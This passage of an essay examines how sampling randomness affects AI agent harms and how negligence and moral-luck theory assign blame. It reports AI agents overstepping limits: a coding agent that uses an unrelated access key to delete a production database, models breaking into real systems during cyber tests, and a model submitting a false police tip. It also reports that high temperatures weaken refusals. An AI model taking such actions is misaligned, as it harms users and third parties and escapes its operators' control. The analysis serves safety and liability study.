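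OpenAI tells customers to remove the temperature setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra always reasons first, so its customers cannot set the temperature. Customers of some smaller models, such as GPT-6 Luna, can switch reasoning off. Google has deprecated the temperature setting for its newest small models, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any value a customer enters.

A setting that has no effect can mislead an investigator. If a deployer set the temperature to 0.2 as a precaution and later moved its agent to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the setting, the code would still contain the 0.2 and no error would appear. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, points out that a successful request doesn't show that the program still behaves as its makers expected. The investigator therefore has to find out which model received the request, and through which intermediary,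 before assuming the run used the temperature in the code.

Control over the seed is also limited. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, fixing it doesn't guarantee the same output from Google's models either. But a deployer that runs an open model on its own computers controls all these settings.

Deployers that can't change the temperature can limit what an agent writes in other ways. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests structured schemas, which restrict an output to a set form. If the schema for a delete command allowed only the names of temporary folders, random sampling could not produce "customers" as the target.

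### What randomness buys, and what removing it would change

A company that uses sampling has chosen randomness, since its program could always take the highest-scoring token instead. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that always taking that token, known as greedy decoding, can produce bland or repetitive text, while sampling gives the variety that fiction and other open-ended writing need.

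Sampling can also produce better answers. In a method called self-consistency, a program samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the answer that most of them reach. If each attempt is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time. Five identical greedy attempts would be no better than one. With sampling, an agent's second attempt may also explore a route that the first one missed.

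The same technique can work as a safeguard. In the earlier example of a delete command at temperature 1, the model had a 4.7% chance of writing "customers" instead of "cache". If the deployer's program drew the folder name five times and used the majority result, that chance would fall to about 0.1%. Voting reduces the risk here only because "cache" was the more likely name, and it would have increased the risk if "customers" had been more likely.

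If the deployer removed every source of variation, including rounding and server load, Firms A and B would either both keep their records or both lose them, because they have the same files and the same prompt. But the total number of deletions across customers with different disks might not change.

Removing randomness would make failures easier to find and repair, but it wouldn't by itself make them less frequent. One run would show what the agent would do every time with a given disk and prompt, and after an accident the deployer could reproduce the failure and check that the repair worked. But a fault triggered by a common folder layout would affect every customer with that layout.

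### Keeping refusals stable at high temperatures

A company can also remove randomness from only some of a model's decisions. High temperatures weaken refusals of dangerous requests because they make unlikely openings more probable, including some that lead to compliance. Howard and colleagues' remedy, refusal-gated decoding, first writes an answer greedily and compares it, token by token, with a list of phrases that open refusals. Once the text matches none of them, the program discards it and samples a new answer at the high temperature. If the text still matches when it ends, the user receives the greedy refusal.

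The check is usually short because refusals use similar wording. With greedy decoding, the small model Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests from a standard set and began 87 of those refusals with "I'm sorry, but I".

The researchers tested seven open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts. At temperature 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals given under greedy decoding, and refusal-gated decoding preserved 98.3%. The benefit was greater when they drew ten answers to each prompt. With ordinary sampling, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Refusal-gated decoding cut this to 1.5% to 11.9%. For prompts the models didn't refuse, it added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time and left sampling unchanged in at least 98.1% of cases. Most products use a temperature below 2, so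 the gain at ordinary settings is probably smaller.

The method preserves the refusals the model gives under greedy decoding, whether or not they are sensible. If the model would comply with a dangerous request under greedy decoding, the method adds no protection. It would not have helped firm A either, because a model has no reason to refuse a request to free disk space.

An agent could still combine the two methods in the same way, sampling while it plans and switching to greedy decoding when it writes the name of a folder to delete. Only whoever runs the model can program this switch. That is the developer for models such as GPT-6 Astra, and it may be the deployer for an open model.

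### Instructions and the software around the model

The deployer's software controls what information the model receives and what happens to the commands it writes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. Their agents had to solve four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and could use specialist models. The researchers varied the information the agent received, how it reasoned, how firmly they asked it to check its work, how long it had, and the size of the model. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times per task.

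The information had the largest effect on results, ahead of model size. In 42% of the configurations, some of the five runs finished and others didn't. Asking the agent to verify its answer made little difference to whether it did, while giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. The study measured success at science, so its results aren't direct evidence about deleted files, but they suggest that a deployer that only tells an agent to be careful has a weaker safeguard than one that builds the check into the software.

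Instructions can also raise the risk. OpenAI offers ready-made wording to deployers who find that GPT-6 Astra asks for approval too often. One passage encourages the agent to "bias towards action" but excludes steps that are "clearly destructive or irreversible". With another, the agent doesn't need permission for reversible tasks or for anything "strongly implied from the task instruction". Firm A's request to free disk space strongly implies deleting something. If a deployer used the second passage without the exception in the first, both companies would have contributed to the result, because OpenAI wrote the wording and the deployer left out the exception.

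Users may give an agent instructions without noticing. OpenAI strongly recommends that customers check the files an agent can read, because Astra can respond to instructions in them. In a coding project, those files often belong to the user.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its side in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both companies have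 an interest in how readers divide the blame, so the points they agree on deserve the most weight.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). It found the access key it needed in a file unrelated to the task, then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

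When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of what caused the command, because the model generated it afterwards, in answer to a question that invited one. But the rules did exist, and Crane says the agent's wording matches both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own rules for the project.

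PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but the key gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this and offered no way to restrict a key. Abdelwahab says narrower keys were available, such as ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. Of the options he describes, only a system meant for outside apps limits a key to particular operations, so a key for the production project alone might still have allowed the deletion.

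Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume on its website, but a deletion command from a program took effect immediately. Railway disclosed this in its documentation. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban reported losing production data through the same command on 13 April, and a Railway employee then explained that such commands bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, and a person can make the same mistake.

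The regular backups were in the same volume and were lost with it. PocketOS's latest backup outside that volume was three months old, so on Saturday morning car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway also had separate off-site disaster backups, which it used to recover the database. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap in the data remained, but Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all its data back. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane also said the data had been restored.

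Four companies held the controls:

| Company | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | How readily the model attempts destructive actions |
| Cursor (deployer) | The agent's standing instructions, and whether its software stops dangerous commands |
| PocketOS (user) | The choice of agent and model, the project rules, the key left where the agent could read it, and backups outside Railway |
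| Railway (host) | What the key allowed, how quickly a deletion took effect, and where it kept backups |

Railway doesn't fit the usual division into developer, deployer and user, yet it held several of the most effective controls. It has since given customers 48 hours to undo deletions that programs request, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), and Abdelwahab says it also delays deleting the backups. These changes leave the agent just as likely to issue the command but make the result much easier to reverse.

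Crane argues that written instructions can only advise a model, so the systems that carry out its commands have to enforce them. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) similarly observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. Without a working key, the agent could not have deleted the database, whatever the random draws.

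As with the Antigravity deletion, we can't infer the harm rate from a single incident, so Crane's description of the outcome as "inevitable" goes beyond the evidence. A second Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's built-in agent deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. Two reports make the danger more credible, but nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent met a similar problem and stopped to ask.

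### The number of runs and the user's own choices

A user decides how often to run the task, and a deployer decides how many customers to serve and whether the agent tries again after a failure. Some products run several attempts and keep the best. If an agent made five complete attempts on firm A's live disk, the chance of at least one deletion would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. If it instead worked on copies of the disk and applied only the chosen result, a deletion in a rejected attempt would harm nobody. A deployer who keeps the attempts away from live data can therefore use them to improve the agent's results without adding much risk. Rerunning a prompt in order to cause harm is a different kind of choice and matters mainly to criminal law.

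The user also chooses the wording of the prompt. Firm A might have lowered the harm rate by naming the folders to clear. But firm B entered the same prompt, so the wording can't explain why firm A's records disappeared and firm B's survived. Firm A could also have kept a backup that the agent had no permission to change, which would have reduced the $50,000 loss but left the harm rate at 1 in 1,000.

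The table sets out who controlled what in the two firms' case.

| Party | Control point | In the two firms' case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and safety testing | Left the model able to choose the wrong folder |
| Developer | Default sampling settings, and whether customers may change them | The same for both firms |
| Deployer | Temperature and seed, where the developer allows changes | The same for both firms |
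| Deployer | Instructions and surrounding software | No check on which folder the agent was about to delete |
| Deployer | Tools and permissions | The agent could delete customer records |
| Deployer | Confirmation step | Left out; it would have cut the harm rate to 1 in 10,000 |
| Deployer | Number of customers and automatic retries | About ten deletions expected in 10,000 runs |
| User | Wording of the prompt | Identical at both firms |
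| User | Number of runs | One at each firm |
| User, and any company that hosts its data | Backups | Would reduce the loss but not the harm rate |
| Nobody | The random draws | The only difference between firm A and firm B |

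## Judging whether taking the risk was careless

The deployer could have added a confirmation step to its agent but didn't. To decide whether that was negligent, a court has to judge the choice by what could be known when the deployer made it, and nobody knew then which customers would lose data. Firm A's loss gives it a reason to sue but doesn't show that the deployer was careless, because a customer can lose data by chance even when the deployer has taken reasonable care.

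### Duty, breach and foreseeability

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss. Negligence is part of tort law, which lets people sue for wrongs other than broken contracts. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

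The duty of care is usually easy to establish when the risk is to people or objects. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of US law that judges often follow, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. Firm A's position is weaker because, as Ramakrishnan explains, negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and courts disagree about whether deleted data count as damaged property. Without that duty, firm A would have to rely on its contract with the deployer.

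If a court does find a duty, it then has to decide whether the deployer took as much care as a reasonable company in its position would have. A reasonable company guards against risks it can foresee, so the deployer will probably argue that it couldn't have foreseen the deletion.

### Unpredictable actions with predictable rates

Courts require a defendant to have foreseen the general kind of harm, but not the particular victim or day. The deployer is right that nobody could have told firm A that morning that this run would go wrong. But a firm can know how often something goes wrong without knowing when it will happen, just as an airline knows how many suitcases it loses per thousand without knowing which one it will lose tomorrow.

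A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows that the risk of harm can be predictable even when the outcome of a single run is not. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Nobody could have predicted whether the model would stay within bounds in a 44th run, but anyone who had seen the first 43 would have known that the risk was large.

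A company has to think of a failure before it can measure it. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argue that one concrete example, such as an agent altering records, lets developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. After the Antigravity and PocketOS deletions, a company that sells a file-deleting agent can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen a wrong deletion. Deployers also have warning of the risk, because they can read published test results before deciding what an agent may delete. In the test that had models continue from shortly before a destructive action, *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports a rate of 18 to 25% for Claude Mythos Preview, about half that of Claude Opus 4.6.

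Under a 2025 California statute that Ramakrishnan cites, defendants in civil cases can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and sometimes they will be right. For example, a deployer that has tested the agent on many different disks may have had no reason to suspect that one rare folder layout makes it delete everything.

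### Weighing a precaution against the risk

Foreseeing a risk doesn't oblige anyone to remove it at any price. The best-known way of deciding how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo while the attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

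$$B < P \times L$$

Without the confirmation step, a run of the two firms' agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, so the expected loss is $50. With the step, the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss is $5. The step's $2 cost is far less than the $45 of expected loss it prevents, so by this test the deployer was careless to omit it.

Changing one or two of the numbers can reverse the verdict. In each row below, the step still prevents nine deletions in ten.

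| Change to the case | Expected loss prevented per run | Cost of the step per run | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45 | $2 | Yes |
| Harm rate is 1 in 100,000 | $0.45 | $2 | No |
| A specialist has to review each deletion | $45 | $60 | No |
| The lost records are worth $1,000 | $0.90 | $2 | No |
| Harm rate is 1 in 100,000 and the loss is $5 million | $45 | $2 | Yes |

A $2 step that guards against a $50,000 loss is worth its cost if the harm rate is above 1 in 22,500. Even a rough estimate of the rate can be enough to show this. Ten deletions in 10,000 runs leave a nearly fourfold range for the true rate, but the step would be worth its cost anywhere in that range. Showing that the step isn't worth its cost takes far more testing. By the rule of three, a deployer would need about 67,500 runs without harm to show that the rate was below the threshold.

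The person suing also chooses which precaution to argue the defendant should have taken. If confirming every deletion annoyed customers enough to lose the deployer $60 of business per run, firm A could instead propose a confirmation only for deletions outside the temporary folders. Most runs would never trigger it. Showing that one safeguard was too expensive is therefore not enough to show that the defendant took reasonable care.

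American jurors seldom see Hand's formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Jurors may also dislike a company that put a price on its customers' losses, even if its arithmetic was sound. The formula also leaves out whether it is fair for the deployer to save the $2 while firm A suffers the loss. And P must be the probability that a reasonable deployer would have estimated at the time. If an investigator measures 1 in 1,000 after the accident, the court must still decide whether the deployer knew that figure or would have learned it from tests it should have run.

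### When a small risk becomes a certainty

The number of runs does not affect the result of Hand's test when a precaution costs the same on every run. Over 10,000 runs, the step costs $20,000 and prevents nine deletions worth $450,000, which is the same ratio as for one run. The number of runs does matter when the cost is fixed. An equally effective check that cost $100,000 to build and nothing to run would pay for itself after about 2,200 runs. A start-up whose customers will run the agent 100 times could reasonably go without it, but a company expecting a million runs could not. The same reasoning applies to the cost of testing, so large deployers have to look harder for rare failures than small ones do.

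Scale also changes what the deployer knows. Over 10,000 runs, the deployer can be 99.995% sure that the agent will destroy at least one customer's records. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) quote a rule from the second edition of the Restatement that someone who knows a consequence is substantially certain and still acts counts as having desired it. On a literal reading of that rule, the deployer destroyed those records intentionally. That would matter because intentional wrongs can bring punitive damages and liability insurance usually excludes them.

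The legal scholar Kenneth Simons rejects this kind of inference in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes knowing that one's act will harm a particular person (individualised knowledge) from knowing that an activity with many small risks will eventually harm somebody (statistical knowledge). He argues that acting on statistical knowledge is ordinarily much less culpable and often not wrong at all. A company that builds a skyscraper can predict that some workers will get hurt, but few people would say that it hurt them knowingly in the way an attacker does. If enough small risks added up to intentional harm, every large carmaker and hospital would be an intentional wrongdoer merely because of its size. The commentary to the third edition of the Restatement similarly limits the substantial-certainty rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group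 within a limited area.

The case against Simons is that losing its records harms a customer just as much whether or not the deployer could have named that customer in advance. The deployer also made a single decision to leave out the step in all 10,000 runs, and the foreseeable result was ten losses instead of one. Describing that decision as 10,000 separate tiny risks makes it look more innocent than it was. Jurors can find this argument persuasive. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, the jury heard that Ford knew of the danger and could have reduced it for a few dollars a car. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

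Simons has the better of the argument about intention, but his distinction doesn't excuse the deployer.

 

Leaving out a $2 step is careless whether or not anyone calls the resulting losses intentional, and a deployer that knew about the ten expected deletions can't say it didn't foresee them. If such a deployer had no good reason to go ahead, its conduct may also be reckless, which matters in criminal law.

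Statistical knowledge can become individualised. If the deletions all come from one unusual folder layout, a deployer that finds the layout can look up which customer has it. If the deployer then lets that customer's run go ahead, it knows whose records the agent will destroy.

### Judging people when the agent has no intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, and an AI agent has no human-like intentions. Ayres and Balkin worry that companies could escape such rules by having software do the work. They propose that when a rule requires intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. When a human would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose, they propose that courts hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care. A company that replaces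 an employee with an agent would then owe its customers at least as much care as before.

Ayres and Balkin defend this by considering why courts look at a defendant's state of mind at all. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state can't convict someone for online threats without showing that they had some understanding that their words were threatening, because a stricter rule might frighten people out of lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

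The standard of reasonable care suits sampled actions well. The deployer set up the agent the same way for firms A and B, so a court would reach the same verdict on the deployer's conduct from either run. Under Ayres and Balkin's similar proposal for copyright, courts would consider whether the company had done enough to reduce the risk of copying, rather than whether each output copies a protected work.

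Presuming what an agent intended works less well. Deleting the customer records was a foreseeable consequence of the prompt at both firms, so a court would have to presume either that the agent intended to delete them even at firm B, where it didn't, or that its intentions changed with a random number. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and instead proposes a list of factors for deciding when conduct should count as intentional. An agent that spent hours working around obstacles would meet such a test more easily than one that picked the wrong folder name.

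Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, an AI company could be liable for defaming a politician through carelessness alone, while a newspaper in the United States is liable only if it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. They argue that the company is more like the maker of a badly designed product than a newspaper, since a model doesn't research a story as a journalist does. Users would have duties too. Someone who asks a model for a list of a person's crimes should expect it to make some up, and should check the list before publishing any of it.

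### Whether ordinary negligence is enough

Legal scholars have mostly considered negligence a poor fit for AI and have proposed replacing it, often with strict liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence because foundation models (general-purpose models, such as the one inside the two firms' agent) can do many things and cause harm in many ways. Product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it may not cover harm from a model that a developer uses only internally, gives away, or fails to protect from thieves. The duty to take reasonable care covers all of these. Negligence also lets a court count a model's benefits to people who never pay for it, while strict liability might lead developers to withhold useful abilities.

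Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law has gaps. If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, existing rules may give the customer nothing, because the loss is purely financial. He would have courts extend the developer's duty to cover the release of agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. Courts could also extend it to behaviour that violates clear safety expectations. The second extension would help Firm A more, since any customer would expect a disk-cleaning agent to leave customer records alone, whereas a person who deleted them by mistake might have committed no intentional wrong. He also proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence, to spare victims the expense of proving what the developer did wrong.

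In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that ordinary tort law needs only limited changes. He thinks many scholars assume without good reason that AI is too unpredictable for existing rules. Doctors also work with uncertain outcomes, and courts have long handled cases in which nobody can be sure what a treatment would have achieved. Herbosch sees the real difficulties in systems that are very complex or opaque, and in those that bring large benefits to outsiders. He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI and can decide how much to use it, such as the driver of a self-driving car, from people who are exposed to it without their knowledge and have no such control, such as a hospital patient.

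Deletions by a sampled agent support Herbosch on this point, because an investigator can rerun the agent to estimate how likely the deletion was. That estimate is often harder to make for a human employee. But Herbosch limits his argument to systems built for specific tasks, and the agents of late 2026 can do almost anything a person can do at a computer. The harder job for their makers is to think of the situations worth testing, and Anthropic's disclosures in the autumn of 2026 show how difficult that is.

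### What a developer can be said to have known

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by the company's models: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the cases it had found so far as having "minimal real-world impact".

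The most widely reported case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It opened a police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a made-up witness account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

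That list is good evidence of what Anthropic foresaw. A company that forbids destructive submissions has recognised that its model might submit something harmful, even if nobody could have predicted a false murder tip on that particular page. Anthropic could have closed the gap with little effort by forbidding all form submissions or blocking them in software. It hasn't published the number of runs in this exercise, so outsiders can't calculate the harm rate for Hand's formula.

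According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic had no actual knowledge of it until 28 September, when it found the tip in its own logs. The company had held the evidence for those 72 days. Whether a court would treat it as having known during that time depends on how soon a reasonable developer would have searched the logs.

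Anthropic's more serious incidents raise the same issue. In four cases, its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have had no internet connection. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic found the first three in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, which it began after a similar incident at OpenAI. The earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic's 9 September assessment added a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed. The company then ran a simple filter for signs of internet access over about 481 million records and had Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other cases as severe. Anthropic was evidently able to run a search on this scale in August, which makes it harder to argue that a smaller one would have been too burdensome in the spring.

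According to the same assessment, Anthropic had already described milder forms of the behaviour in earlier system cards, including reckless searches for login credentials by Claude Mythos Preview, but its checks before release gave no warning of anything this severe. When the company later rebuilt the scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

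If harm occurs in 80% of runs, the chance of seeing none in ten test runs is about 1 in 10 million, so randomness didn't hide this danger. Anthropic says it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within its scope. The overall record would have looked reassuring, since the first three incidents involved six runs out of roughly 141,000, or about 1 in 23,500. Both rates are correct for their own conditions, and a developer that knew only the lower one could have misjudged the danger without being careless in its arithmetic.

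The stronger argument for carelessness is that the test environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as it intended. It meant to isolate them, so it understood the risk, and checking a connection is much easier than predicting what a model will do with one. The company has since tightened its controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops a test when a model unexpectedly gets internet access. These facts come from Anthropic's own account, though it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, broad access to investigate.

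### When measuring a risk creates evidence

A plaintiff's lawyer could use much of this material. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and this is his main worry about liability. Suppose the two firms' deployer runs its agent 10,000 times before release and records ten deletions. If it then releases the agent without the confirmation step, firm A can use that record to prove that the deployer knew about the risk. If the deployer never tested the agent, firm A has to pay an expert to reconstruct the risk. In the Pinto case, Ford's own crash tests were part of the evidence against it.

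Negligence law partly addresses unknown risks, because failing to test can itself be careless. If each test run costs $1, the deployer could spend $10,000 to discover a danger that will cost its customers about $500,000 over the next 10,000 runs. A reasonable company would run those tests, and if the deployer didn't, a court could hold it responsible for what they would have revealed. Good results would also protect the deployer, since a measured failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would show that the safety step wasn't worth its cost.

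This answer works for risks that any competent company would look for, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, but it works badly for the unfamiliar risks that concern Ramakrishnan, where a victim would struggle to prove that anyone should have run the test. US federal courts generally don't allow evidence of a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. No general rule gives the same protection to a test done before the accident. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after harm has occurred aren't enough on their own, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate.

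Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that after Anthropic briefed the White House, officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. A company can then no longer keep quiet about an incident it finds, but it will have nothing to report if it never searches its logs.

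## Deciding whether a bad outcome adds to the blame

The deployer was equally careless towards firms A and B when it left out the $2 confirmation step. But firm A lost its customer records and firm B lost nothing. If the deployer deserves more blame for firm A's loss, that is only because of a random draw. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck.

### The problem Nagel and Williams raised

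Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams set out the modern version of the problem in two 1976 articles. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, quotes Nagel's example of a truck driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and the truck can't stop, the driver will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has only a small lapse to blame himself for. He is equally negligent in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child appears.

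Two common beliefs conflict here. The first is the control principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states as the view that people are morally assessable only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in things beyond their control. The second belief is that the driver who kills a child is more to blame than the one who gets home safely. Nagel calls luck in how one's actions turn out "resultant luck."

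Firms A and B are most like the two drivers in how they treated their own customers. Suppose neither firm made a backup before letting the agent delete files. Firm A's customers find that their orders are gone and blame the firm. Firm B took the same risk with its customers' data, but those customers will never hear of it.

The deployer's position is slightly different, because a single company dealt with both firms. To compare a lucky deployer with an unlucky one, we need a second company that sells the same agent without the confirmation step. If each company has 1,000 customers who run the task once, each has a 37% chance of no deletions, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. One company could easily have no deletions while the other's agent destroys one customer's records, although both companies behaved identically.

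### When the outcome is evidence of carelessness

People blame carelessness more when it ends badly, partly because outsiders rarely know how careless someone was and a bad result is a clue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the epistemic argument. Similarly, people think worse of a murderer than of someone who tries to kill and misses, partly because success suggests a more serious plan.

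The same reasoning applies to an agent whose harm rate nobody has measured. Suppose firm A knows only that the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and considers the two equally likely. The agent then deletes firm A's records on its first run. This is 100 times as likely at the higher rate, so the probability that the agent has the higher rate rises from 50% to 99%. Firm B's harmless run leaves that probability at almost exactly 50%. Firm A therefore has good reason to think worse of the deployer than firm B does, even though both bought the same product.

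A bad outcome is weaker evidence that an agent is dangerous when the agent has run many times. If a journalist learns only that at least one of 10,000 customers lost records, the probability that the agent is the more dangerous one rises to just 91%, because even the safer one had nearly a 10% chance of causing at least one loss among that many customers.

Once an investigator has measured the harm rate and found out what the deployer knew, they learn nothing more from firm A's loss about how careless the deployer was. Investigators can almost never isolate carelessness this well with human drivers, because nobody can rerun a driver's morning 10,000 times. Someone who knows all this and still blames the deployer more for firm A than for firm B must think the outcome matters in itself.

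### Equal blame for more things

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman denies that a bad outcome adds to the blame. He separates the scope of responsibility, or what someone is responsible for, from its degree, or how much they are to blame. If two drivers are equally careless and only one kills a child, that driver is responsible for a death, but both are equally to blame. On this view, the deployer with one ruined customer has more to answer for than its lucky competitor, but it is no worse a company, and both deserve the same blame for leaving out the step.

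Enoch and Marmor (2007), in *The case against moral luck*, also deny that luck changes how much blame someone deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a later argument by David Enoch about a basketball coach choosing which player takes the last shot in a tied game. We can judge whether she chose sensibly, given the odds, without knowing whether the ball went in. Enoch thinks moral judgment can work the same way. He adds that we have reason to care about such judgments because how well someone handled the odds predicts their future behaviour better than one result does. When firm B decides whether to keep using the agent, it should look at the measured rate of 1 in 1,000 and ignore its own good run.

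Matt Talbert (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by considering causation. In his example, two assassins shoot the same victim, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In a variation, the victim is tougher and it takes both bullets to kill him. Theories of causation differ on which pair of assassins contributed more to the death, but Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle that dispute to know how much to blame them. He reasons that if the size of someone's causal contribution doesn't affect how much they are to blame, the outcome doesn't either. If he is right, we could judge the deployer before experts had worked out how much the model's training and the missing step each contributed to the deletion.

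However, Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* compares the two drivers with two corrupt judges, each of whom would take a bribe if offered one. Only one gets an offer, which is also a matter of luck, so anyone who consistently ignores luck must blame both judges equally. Zimmerman accepts this, and holds that people can be to blame because of what they would have done, even if they did nothing. A software company that would have left out the confirmation step, but whose agent happens to have no power to delete files, would then be as much to blame as the deployer. Few people will believe that, and no court could apply it. It seems more reasonable to blame only those who exposed someone to a risk. That would include the deployer, which exposed both firms, but not the other company, which exposed nobody.

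### The case for counting the outcome

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, points out that we resent people who cause harm more than people who merely risk it, and that we feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more to blame. Hartman also argues that luck can make someone more blameworthy. If they are right, the deployer that ruined one customer is more to blame than its lucky competitor.

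Moore's evidence fits firm A, which will certainly resent the deployer more than firm B does. But firm B may be calm because it doesn't know about the risk. If it learned that the deployer had saved $2 by exposing its records to the same risk, it would have grounds for resentment too. Firm A's extra resentment is easy to understand, but that doesn't prove it is justified.

People who think bad outcomes add to the blame also have to say how much each one adds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Steven Sverdlik's doubts that they can. Over 10,000 runs, the deployer should expect ten deletions, but the actual number will be from 4 to 17 more than 97% of the time. If one company has 7 deletions and an equally careless one has 13, it's hard to believe that the second is nearly twice as much to blame. It's also odd that a company would become worse because another run went wrong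 while its staff were asleep.

The dispute matters less as the number of runs grows. Over a million runs, the number of deletions will usually fall within about 6% of the expected 1,000, so two equally careless deployers will have nearly the same record. A deployer that uses the confirmation step would expect about 100. At that scale, the outcomes reflect the companies' choices, so anyone who judges by results will rank the companies correctly, though chance still determines who is harmed. Chance most affects how people judge small deployers and individual users such as firm A, whose single run either destroys the records or doesn't.

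Zimmerman's distinction is the more convincing answer for the deployer. Losing the records is one of the things the deployer has done, and it is why firm A in particular has a complaint. But the loss doesn't make the decision to leave out a $2 step any more careless than it was at the time.

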